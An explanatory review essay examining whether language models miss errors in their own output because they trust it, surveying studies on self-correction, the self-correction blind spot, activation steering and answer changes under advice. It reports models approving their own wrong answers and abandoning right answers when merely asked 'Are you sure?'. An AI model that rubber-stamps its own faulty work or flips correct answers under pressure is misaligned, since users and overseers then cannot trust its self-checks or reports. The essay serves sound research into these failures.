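# Do language models miss their own errors because they trust their own output?

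## What self-trust is meant to explain, and the rival explanations

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers now often have the same model do a piece of work and then check it. Coding agents review their own pull requests (proposed changes to a program), as *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes, and assistants that use software tools judge whether their own next action is safe. This checking is called self-monitoring, which means detecting and reporting errors or risks in one's own output. Models often do it badly. One explanation, borrowed from human psychology, is that models trust their output because it is their own.

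*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical example of a missed error. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered no, because it claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. They tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT this way on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had used to support wrong answers when it was shown them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

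So ignorance probably does not explain most of these errors, but it is too early to conclude that self-trust does. The follow-up question was worded differently, left out the earlier answer and was asked in a new conversation, and any of these changes could have made the difference. Also, the correct reply to every follow-up in the primality set is "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would score well without checking anything.

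### How a model reads its own words

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model takes in every token so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the end. For a prompt *x* and an answer of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

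Everything to the right of each bar is input, and from the second factor onwards that input includes the model's own earlier words, which it cannot delete. Under greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), the model always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures let it pick less probable ones.

This is enough to produce the 9677 error. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" in about 96% of its answers. Testing whether a number of that size is prime takes several steps of calculation, and Zhang, Press and colleagues argue from complexity theory that this kind of network cannot do them all before producing its first token. The opening word is therefore partly a guess. Once "no" is in the input, the most likely continuation is a factorisation, so the model produces one. This account does not require the model to have any view about who wrote the "no".

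A chat is also a single sequence of tokens. Special markers, called the chat template, divide it into a user turn, which holds the user's text, and an assistant turn, which holds the model's. The markers are only tokens, so an experimenter can put any text after either one. A prefill is text that an experimenter places in the assistant turn as if the model had written it. Text is on-policy if the model being tested generated it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Prefills are usually off-policy. A reviewer in a fresh context sees the work in a new conversation, without the exchange that led to it.

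Two measures recur in experiments on confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured it by expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

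ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, and guessing scores 0.5. A model that is right on 75% of questions and reports 75% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Leniency could therefore affect one measure and not the other. If a model added ten points of confidence to everything it had written, its calibration would change but its AUROC would not, since its answers would keep the same ranking. Leniency lowers AUROC only if it raises the ratings of wrong answers more than those of right ones.

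### Three claims inside the self-trust explanation

According to the self-trust explanation, a model judges text more leniently because the text is its own. This involves separate claims about recognition, leniency and causes, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Recognition means that the model identifies its own text from a cue in the input. The cue could be the assistant turn, a sentence such as "you wrote this earlier", or the style of the text. *Self-Attribution Bias* argues for recognition "in some way" but does not settle on a cue. The cue matters in practice because an experimenter who removes the wrong one will see no effect and may conclude that there was no bias.

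Leniency means that a model scores the same text higher when it attributes the text to itself than when it attributes it to someone else. In symbols, this is *s*(*x*, own) > *s*(*x*, other), where *s* is the score the model gives text *x* under each attribution. Holding *x* fixed is the hard part, since a model's own answers differ from other people's in quality, length and difficulty as well as in authorship.

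The causal claim is that errors get through because of this leniency. Suppose the checker approves any text that scores at least *t*. Self-trust then explains the approval of a wrong text exactly when *s*(*x*, other) < *t* ≤ *s*(*x*, own). A wrong text that scores at least *t* whoever wrote it would have passed anyway. So a model could reliably give its own texts higher scores, with hardly any of its missed errors resulting from that leniency.

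### The rivals

The simplest rival explanation is a knowledge gap, where the model misses the error because it lacks the right answer. A model that has learned the wrong date for a treaty will write that date and mark it correct on review, and would also mark it correct in someone else's essay.

A broader version of this explanation is that the errors are correlated, meaning that one cause produces both the mistake and the failure to notice it. The cause may be missing knowledge, but it may also be how the model tends to read a problem. A model that misreads a word problem on the first pass is likely to misread it on the second.

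Another possible explanation is position. A model may treat text in the assistant turn differently because of where it appears, whoever wrote it. In ordinary use the model's own words always appear there, so position is easy to mistake for authorship. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for instance, use the name "ownership bias" for a comparison in which they put each of four multiple-choice options in turn into the assistant message and then into the user message. This design varies only where an option appears, and the model can have preferred at most one of the four.

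Whether an error appears in the assistant turn or the user turn may matter because of how models are trained. Most published text has already had its mistakes removed, and example conversations for chat models mostly show good answers. A model trained on few assistant turns that state something false and then retract it is unlikely to predict a retraction. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) attributes its "self-correction blind spot", a shortfall in correcting errors in the assistant turn compared with the user turn, to training data of this kind. In 2023, Zhang, Press and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which was to fine-tune models on wrong solutions followed by an apology and the right solution.

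Evaluator noise is another possible explanation. When the judge cannot solve a question, its verdicts are close to random, regardless of who wrote the answers. A small sample of such verdicts can look like favouritism towards its own answers.

Finally, models may lack internal machinery for checking. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, give the clearest form of the argument, though they go on to argue against it. Suppose a model's only measure of confidence is the probability with which it generated the answer. Under greedy decoding the chosen answer is the one with the highest probability, so by that measure the model can never conclude that it was wrong. Detection needs a second signal, at least partly separate from the one that produced the answer. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*,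 start from psychology and reach a bleaker view. Metacognition, the regulation of one's own thinking, has two parts: monitoring, which notices that something is going wrong, and control, which puts it right. They hold that language models lack both, and they trace five symptoms to the lack:

- neglect of whether a source is valid
- susceptibility to repetition
- neglect of base rates
- decisions by frequency
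- faulty inference from nested data, such as applying a group average to an individual

The proposal is theoretical, and its main examples are about what models learn from training data, such as a claim that gains weight because many websites copied it. It applies indirectly to a model that rereads its own answer.

These explanations make different predictions when an experimenter keeps an error in the conversation and changes what surrounds it.

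| Explanation | The same text moves to the user turn | The same text stays in place, attributed to someone else | Another model's equally wrong text takes its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-trust | Detection rises if the turn is the cue to authorship | Detection rises if the model goes by the attribution | Detection rises if style is the cue |
| Knowledge gap | No change | No change | No change, if the new error is equally beyond the model's knowledge |
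| Correlated errors | No change | No change | Detection rises where the other model erred for a different reason |
| Position in the assistant turn | Detection rises | No change | No change |
| Few correction examples in training | Detection rises | No change | No change |
| Evaluator noise | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Missing machinery | No change | No change | Detection rises only where the new answer differs from the one the model would give |

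Moving the text to the user turn cannot separate self-trust from the effect of position, and swapping in another model's text cannot separate it from correlated errors. Changing only the stated author is the cleanest of the three tests, but naming an author can also create expectations. A model may check work more carefully when it is attributed to "a student" than to "an expert", for reasons unrelated to trust in its own output.

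Several of the rival explanations can be true together. A knowledge gap is one source of both correlated errors and noise, since a judge that does not know the answer has to guess. Thin training on corrections would explain why position matters, so the training and position explanations predict the same results in all three tests, and only changing the training can distinguish them. Self-trust can also coexist with a knowledge gap, each causing different errors. The strong form of the missing-machinery explanation is harder to combine with the rest. If a model catches an error in the user turn but misses the same error in the assistant turn, it has some means of catching it, and the open question is why it did not use it in the assistant turn.

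### Labels from human psychology

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from research on people. Choice-supportive bias is the tendency to look back on an option more favourably because one chose it. *Self-Attribution Bias* takes it as the model for its own finding and cites psychological work from 2000. In psychology, commitment means holding to a position because one has already taken it, and Zhang, Press and colleagues write that language models "over-commit" to early mistakes. The bias blind spot is people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* uses a similar name but treats the likeness as superficial.

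Labels such as choice-supportive bias describe a pattern of behaviour. Explanations for the human patterns include distorted memory, self-esteem and the wish to look consistent to others, but applying the label to a model does not show that the same explanations hold. The behaviour in the 9677 case looks like commitment, but next-token prediction can explain it without any wish to be consistent. Choice-supportive bias requires a choice, and a model that rates a prefill more highly has not chosen it, so something else must raise the score.

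One way to test whether "self-trust" is the right label is to check whether models show other human biases too, and the evidence is mixed. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which GPT-3 made human-like intuitive errors that ChatGPT and GPT-4 largely avoided. It also cites a study in which popular models, especially after training on human preferences, generally failed to reproduce human biases in answering questionnaires.

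### The self-correction debate

Early results were encouraging. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and revise it using those comments, for up to four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. GPT-4's score on dialogue rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, though GPT-4 was also grading its own revisions.

Mathematics was the exception. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good. Since only 74.8% of its first answers were right, it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Over-trust could produce this result, but so could an inability to find mathematical errors. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points.

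*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the role of that outside source. It calls revision without external feedback intrinsic self-correction, and found that earlier successes on reasoning tasks had relied on the answer key to stop revision once the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of common-sense questions. Without it, one round of self-correction lowered the score to 38.1%. On school mathematics, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, a loss of 13 questions in a sample of 200.

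The size of the fall depended heavily on the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by only one question in 200 when the prompt asked it to verify its answer and explain. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt of a sentence-writing task from the Self-Refine experiments, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%. Some of the gain in the original experiments had come from giving the model requirements during correction that the first prompt had left out.

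A model that fails to correct its errors may be failing to find them or failing to fix them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two separately. It used 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, each with a label for the first mistake. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location in 52.87% of cases. GPT-4 had not written the solutions, so its misses cannot come from trust in its own text. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not written them either, scored about 15%, lower than PaLM 2's score of about 25% on its own work. General ability therefore seems to matter more than authorship here, and PaLM 2's low score is not clear evidence of leniency toward its own text. The comparison is rough, however, and the researchers warn that PaLM 2's results on its own text are likely to be biased.

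Fixing mistakes went much better. When PaLM 2 was told where the mistake was, it regenerated that step and corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when the location was chosen at random. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions even when given the reference solution, so knowing the right answer is evidently not enough to find the wrong step.

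*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) argued for something close to self-trust. Across six model families, models that refined their own text overrated it and drifted towards their own style, though larger models did so less. (Self-preference, a model judge's tendency to pick its own answer over another model's, is closely related.) *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), however, reported gains with neutrally worded prompts and a temperature of zero. Those conditions do not seem to be sufficient, since GPT-4-Turbo had lost accuracy under both in the 2023 tests. *Decomposing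 LLM Self-Correction* (Li, December 2025) still described recent studies as suggesting that intrinsic self-correction is largely ineffective.

*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, ACL 2025) reports the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with a simple over-trust explanation. The detailed figures are in the preprint (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). Models answered 3,270 yes/no questions and were then told, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, abandoned 58.8% of its right answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers), abandoned 13.2%. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times.

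Over-trust predicts that a model keeps its answer, right or wrong, and that accuracy stays flat. The mathematics results in Self-Refine fit that prediction, but these results do not. From the accuracy figures, we can also estimate that Llama-3.1-8B changed about 67% of its wrong answers and o1-preview about 37%. Llama therefore switched almost regardless of whether its first answer was right. o1-preview changed wrong answers more often than right ones, but about 84% of its first answers were right, so even though it changed only a small share of those, it lost more right answers than it gained through corrections.

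Merely asking a model "Are you sure?" appears to cause many of its reversals of right answers. In Llama-3-8B, the preference for the right answer over the wrong one developed from layer to layer in nearly the same way after "Are you sure?" as after "You are wrong." Repeating the original question at the end of the prompt cut GPT-4o's reversals of right answers from 11.3% to 6.0%. A model could in principle overrate its own text until someone objects and then back down, but self-trust would describe only the first of these behaviours.

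For longer tasks, the same researchers again used labels from human psychology: overthinking, cognitive overload and perfectionism. Their example of cognitive overload is a model that, after a prompt of more than 2,000 tokens, writes "in" where the command syntax requires "in/on". Saying that the model lost a detail in a long input describes this error equally well and assumes less.

They also fine-tuned the models on examples in which the second answer repeats a correct first one, using four examples for Llama and ten for the GPT models. The models then stopped reversing right answers on the yes/no questions. A model that had only learnt to repeat itself would do the same, and Llama's accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 69.6% for its original first answers, which gives little reason to think it learnt more. GPT-4o's accuracy ended 4.1 points above that of its first answers, so it must have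 corrected some wrong ones.

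## The same error in the user's message and in the model's own answer

Asking a model "Are you sure?" can itself make it change its answer. *Self-Correction Bench*, by the independent researcher Ken Tsui, avoids this by putting an error into either the user turn or the assistant turn and recording what the model writes next, without asking it to check anything.

The simplest item pairs the question of what 1 + 1 is with a wrong answer, "The answer is 3." In one version, both are in the user turn. The model replied that the answer was incorrect, gave 2 instead, and suggested using a calculator or counting blocks. In the other version, the question is in the user turn and the wrong answer is a prefill in the assistant turn. The prefill has no end marker, so the model could have continued and corrected the error, but it ended its turn and left 3 as the answer.

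The model corrected the same error in the user's message, so lack of knowledge cannot explain why it missed the error in its own answer. Trust in its own output could explain it, but several other things changed along with the position of the error.

### How the benchmark measures the difference

The benchmark has three datasets, in order of difficulty:

- SCLI5 (short for "Self-correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers. They ask the model to add or subtract one, name the next or previous letter, or pick the larger or smaller of two numbers.
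- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution to each with one deliberate mistake, which could be a misreading of the problem, a bad plan or a slip in carrying it out.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with wrong solutions by a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. These mistakes are real ones that nobody planted.

Tsui tested 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Mistral families, each either a non-reasoning model or run with its reasoning mode off. All the errors were off-policy, meaning that none of these models had written them. In the two mathematics sets, the faulty solution stopped before the final answer, so the model could still recover. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the response reached the right answer.

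The blind spot compares accuracy in the two positions:

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn / accuracy with the error in the user turn)

For example, one version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on GSM8K-SC in 36.3% of cases when the error was in the assistant turn and 55.6% when it was in the user turn. Its blind spot score was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347. A score of 0 means that the error's position made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model never recovered from an error in the assistant turn. A negative score means that the model did better when the error was in the assistant turn.

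Dividing by user-turn accuracy is meant to remove the effect of missing knowledge, because a model that cannot solve a problem should fail in both positions. But a ratio can make a small difference look large. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of two closed models that Tsui tested separately, scored 8.0% on PRM800K-SC when the error was in its own answer and 38.2% when it was in the user's message. That is a gap of 30.2 percentage points and a blind spot of 0.79. On SCLI5, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% and 99.7%, which is a wider gap of 57.0 points but a smaller blind spot of 0.57.

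Across the 14 open models and three datasets, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The table gives the average accuracies, including those for three words Tsui added after the error.

| Condition | SCLI5 | GSM8K-SC | PRM800K-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Error in the assistant turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Assistant turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
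| Assistant turn, followed by "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Assistant turn, followed by "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the trivial errors in the assistant turn, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%, or about one item. Yet Qwen3-14B recovered from 25.4% of the much harder errors in PRM800K-SC, which suggests that its low score on the trivial errors wasn't due to an inability to detect errors in its own turn.

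A likely reason is that "The answer is 3." is a complete reply, so the most probable next token is the one that ends the turn. A half-finished solution requires the model to continue, which gives it a chance to correct the error. Several models, including Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small, often returned empty responses, which the benchmark counts as failures to correct. The blind spot was also much larger on average when the prefill included a final answer. Some failures may therefore come from a tendency to stop after an answer, without any judgement that the answer was right.

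### "Wait" and the training data

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, even though the word contains no information about the right answer and the error stayed in the assistant turn. Most of the models must therefore have been able to correct many of the errors they had let stand, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for those cases.

However, "Wait" hints that something is wrong, and every answer in this benchmark contains an error. The scores therefore don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer, as "Are you sure?" does. Half of the SCLI5 items are also questions about two numbers where the given answer is the wrong one, so a model that always switched to the other number would get all of those items right.

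To test whether a lack of corrections in the training data causes the blind spot, Tsui counted what he calls correction markers, words such as "Wait", "But", "No" and "Hmm" at the start of a sentence. Models used 179.5% more of them on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC, when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own answer. He then counted the same words in eight public training sets. In five ordinary instruction sets, only about 5–10% of the responses contained any. In two large sets generated by reasoning models, the median response contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other.

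The counts fit the training explanation but are only indirect evidence for it. Reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so they would contain more of these words even if the words appeared at the same rate. The public sets also only stand in for the actual training data, which most developers do not publish.

Changing the training is a better test. Fine-tuning on 5,306 reasoning traces reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K-SC, it fell from 0.971 to the 0.347 in the example above. Accuracy with the error in the assistant turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, but accuracy with the error in the user turn fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also lowered the blind spot. If user-turn accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 0.443.

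Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B is a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On a task of tracking objects as they change places, its blind spot was 0.024, compared with 0.864 for Llama-3.3-70B. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, began with "Wait" in 72.5% of the cases where it recovered from an error in GSM8K-SC.

The Qwen3 models give the closest comparison, since the same model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Qwen3-14B averaged 12.1% across the three datasets with reasoning off, 84.3% with it on, and 88.4% with reasoning off and "Wait" added. One word did as much as the whole reasoning mode. (How well reasoning models re-check answers they have already finished is a separate question.)

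These results fit the training explanation well, but they do not rule out self-trust. Training could have produced a leniency towards text in the assistant turn, and further training could have removed it. But the results do show that one word in the same turn is usually enough to overcome any such leniency.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes that the blind spot exists exactly when ρ, a measure of how much an early error grows during generation, is at least 1. It also proposes that a correction word works only if its effect exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). That threshold is zero or negative when ρ is at least 1, so the theory cannot explain why "Wait" works better than "But".

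### Steering the model away from the assistant role

Tsui also looked for a cause inside the models, using a three-step experiment with activation steering. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In activation steering, researchers change these numbers while the model runs to see how its behaviour changes.

The first was to run the model on the GSM8K-SC errors twice, once with each error in the assistant turn and once with it in the user turn. The second was to take the average difference between the two sets of activations:

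*v* = average of (*h*_assistant − *h*_user)

Here *h* stands for the activations, and *v* is the conversational-role direction. It captures how, on average, the model's processing differs between the two positions. The third step was to put the error in the assistant turn again and add a multiple of *v* to the activations as the model wrote its response:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

A negative α subtracts the direction, which makes the activations more like those for an error in the user turn. The words in the conversation don't change.

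One control used a random direction of the same length, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The other used the opposite of *v*, which should make the blind spot worse. The table shows accuracy at α = −3.

| Model and dataset | No steering | Role direction | Random direction | Opposite direction | Error in the user turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
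| Llama-3.1-8B, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 57.6% |

Subtracting the role direction beat the random control by a statistically significant margin in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on SCLI5, which had little blind spot to remove. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone but also worked on the other datasets, so it is not specific to one kind of problem. These results are good evidence that the difference in how models process the two turns helps cause the blind spot.

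The steering results also have limits. For Llama on SCLI5, the random direction lowered accuracy from 13.6% to zero, so the gain looks bigger against that control than against the unsteered model. At α = −5, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K-SC reached 60.8%, but the opposite direction also raised it, to 27.6%, so steering that strongly evidently has other effects. At α = −3, steering closed only 38% of the gap between the two turns for Llama on GSM8K-SC, and 18% for Qwen.

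"Wait" seems to work in a different way. If it only cancelled the effect of the assistant role, it should raise accuracy no more than moving the error to the user turn does, but it raised accuracy further. On SCLI5, average accuracy was 95.7% with "Wait" and 91.0% with the error in the user turn. On PRM800K-SC, Llama-3.3-70B scored 46.0% and 35.9% respectively. The simplest explanation is that sentences beginning with "Wait" usually correct something, so the word makes a correction the likely continuation whatever role the model is in.

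### Role, authorship and task

In the steering experiment, *v* contains everything that differs on average between the two conditions, including both position and apparent author. The result therefore does not establish that *v* represents self-trust, and Tsui claims only that conversational role matters, not that the model relies on authorship.

The two conditions also set the model different tasks. Pointing out an error in the user turn is an obvious way to reply to someone who has just said something false, while an error in the assistant turn is part of a text the model has to continue. A person who takes over a half-finished calculation is less likely to look for mistakes in it than a person asked to comment on it, even if neither of them wrote it.

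In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) made the task more uniform by ending every version with the same request to audit the reasoning. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a passage marked as the model's own thought. In some versions they then repeated the claim word for word in a user message, in the output of a calculator or in a system message labelled "memory". They counted how often the model explicitly said the claim was wrong, using 30 tasks for each combination of model and subject.

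Repeating the claim under another label made the models much more likely to reject it. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected it 16.7% of the time when it appeared only in the thought and 70.0% when it also appeared as a memory. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0% to 86.7%. At least one of the new labels produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations. Repetition alone does not explain this, because repeating the claim inside the thought raised Qwen's rate by only 6.7 points.

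Three details count against reading this result as evidence of self-trust. First, with the claim only in the thought, Qwen still reached the right answer 76.7% of the time and Llama 70.0%, and none of the new labels changed those figures significantly. Both models often worked around the error without mentioning it, so they relied on the claim less than their silence about it suggests.

Second, models rejected the claim much more often when it came from some outside sources than from others. When it appeared as calculator output, Llama rejected it only 3.3% of the time. Replacing the label "memory" with a nonsense word, while keeping the claim in a system message, cut Qwen's rejection rate from 70.0% to 30.0%, no better than putting the claim in plain brackets. If models were lenient only towards their own text, any outside source should have removed the leniency.

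Third, warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors did not help. Qwen rejected the claim 3.3% of the time with the warning, less often than with the ordinary audit request.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the problem is "addressability", meaning whether a model can treat a claim as a separate thing to name and reject. A claim labelled as a memory is easy to refer to ("the memory says..."), while a step in one's own reasoning is not. This explanation is plausible, but it describes the results more than it explains them, and it covers only whether models mention an error. Position also had a large effect on the answer itself. In a separate test on mathematics tasks that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, a false claim planted in its thought ended up in its final answer about 83% of the time, compared with at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an outside source. The prompts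 differed between the two tests, which may be why the planted claim did so much more harm in the second.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) used text that the model had written itself. Qwen3.5-27B answered multiple-choice questions, and Ni then gave the model back its reasoning and answer, followed by a note recommending a different option. In one version the reasoning appeared as the model's previous turn, and in another it appeared in the user turn as another participant's work.

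The attribution made little difference. When the model's first answer was right, seeing the reasoning again made the model less likely to accept a wrong note under either label. When the first answer was wrong, it also made the model less likely to accept a correct note, and the share of errors corrected fell from 80% to 23%. Part of that fall may come from the prompt, which asked the model to keep or change its answer only when it was shown one. The comparison between the two labels does not have this problem, and it suggests that a worked argument makes the model more likely to keep an answer, whoever appears to have written it.

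This is evidence against authorship as the cause, and against any special effect of the assistant turn. But Ni tested only one model, and measured whether it would accept advice, not whether it would notice an error unprompted. The assistant turn could still matter in Tsui's setting, where the model gets no advice and can stop.

### Errors that the models made themselves

Tests with planted errors do not show how much the blind spot matters in ordinary use. A model may easily correct a false claim that it would never have made, and a benchmark built from such claims will show a large gap between how often the model corrects them in the user's message and in its own answer. The errors a model really makes are more likely to be ones it cannot recognise in either place.

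Tsui therefore ran a test with on-policy errors. He took wrong answers that three small models had written and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own as if the user had written them. The errors came from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions written by language models, and from RewardBench 2, which also covers factual questions.

| Model | Source of the errors | Number of errors | Corrected in the user turn |
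|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, factual | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, factual | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 138 | 4.3% |

Moving their own errors to the user turn led the models to correct only 4.3–10.8% of them. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, had recovered from 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC when they were in the user turn. Some of the difference arises because ProcessBench has harder problems, including questions from mathematical olympiads. But leaving out its two hardest sources raised the figures only to 10.5–12.5%.

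The blind-spot formula would hide this result. The models had left all of these errors uncorrected, so accuracy in the assistant turn is zero by construction. For Qwen2-7B on ProcessBench, the blind spot is therefore 1 − 0/0.061 = 1, the maximum, although the difference is only about six errors in every hundred.

The 4.3–10.8% is a lower bound on the share of errors the models could correct, because a model that left an error uncorrected may still have been able to fix it. The prompt did not ask the model to look for mistakes, so it may have noticed some without saying so, or might have found them if asked directly. The results with "Wait" show how much of this ability can go unused until something triggers it.

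The remaining errors, roughly nine in ten, are therefore ambiguous. A knowledge gap or correlated errors could explain them without any leniency. Alternatively, the model may have been able to correct an error but failed to do so in both the user's message and its own answer, which would make it equally lenient towards the user and itself.

Even the errors that the models did correct are not all evidence of self-trust. Changing the prompt can by itself change a model's answer, and some of the new answers will be right by chance. The samples are also small. The 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions has a margin of error of 5.1 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero.

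In this test, self-trust can account for at most about one in ten of the missed errors, since the models left the rest uncorrected even when those errors seemed to come from the user. The 64.5% average shows that a conversation's layout can stop a model from correcting errors it is able to correct. It does not mean that an error's position, let alone self-trust, causes 64.5% of the errors that models miss in their own work.

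## Changing an answer when the earlier one is visible or hidden

Moving an error from one turn to the other changes both its position and its apparent author. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London instead varied whether a model could see its first answer when it answered again. In a control experiment, they also varied which source the prompt gave for that first answer.

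The main task was to choose between two latitudes for a city, for instance 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true one, which kept Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, at about 75% correct. A second prompt then repeated the question and offered advice from "another LLM". This adviser did not exist, so the researchers could set everything about it. They varied three things:

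- the model's first answer stayed visible, or "xx" replaced it
- the adviser chose the same option (supporting advice), the other option (contrary advice) or "xx" (neutral advice)
- the adviser's stated accuracy ran from 50% to 100% in steps of ten

That makes 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each. Hiding the answer works because a model's only record of a conversation is the text in its input. Unlike a person, who would remember the first choice, Gemma had to answer from scratch. A "change" in the hidden condition therefore means only that two separate answers differ.

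The researchers did not ask Gemma how confident it was. They read its confidence from the raw scores, called logits, that it gave to "a" and "b" as the next token after "My answer is:". For logits *x*_a and *x*_b, the confidence in "a" is

confidence(a) = exp(*x*_a/τ) / (exp(*x*_a/τ) + exp(*x*_b/τ))

Dividing by τ makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers chose τ = 3.3 because it gave the best calibration on 40,000 other questions. If "a" leads by 5, the confidence is 0.99 without the correction and 0.82 with it. They took the same measurement after "My final answer is:", always for the option that Gemma had chosen first.

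### The effect of seeing the first answer

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Neutral | about 12% | 0% |
| Supporting | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is an estimate from the other figures in its column. About four-fifths of the gap between the averages comes from contrary advice. The neutral condition is the cleaner comparison because it gave the model no new information. In that condition, the model changed about one answer in eight when its first answer was hidden and none when it was visible. Its confidence was almost exactly right on average when the answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

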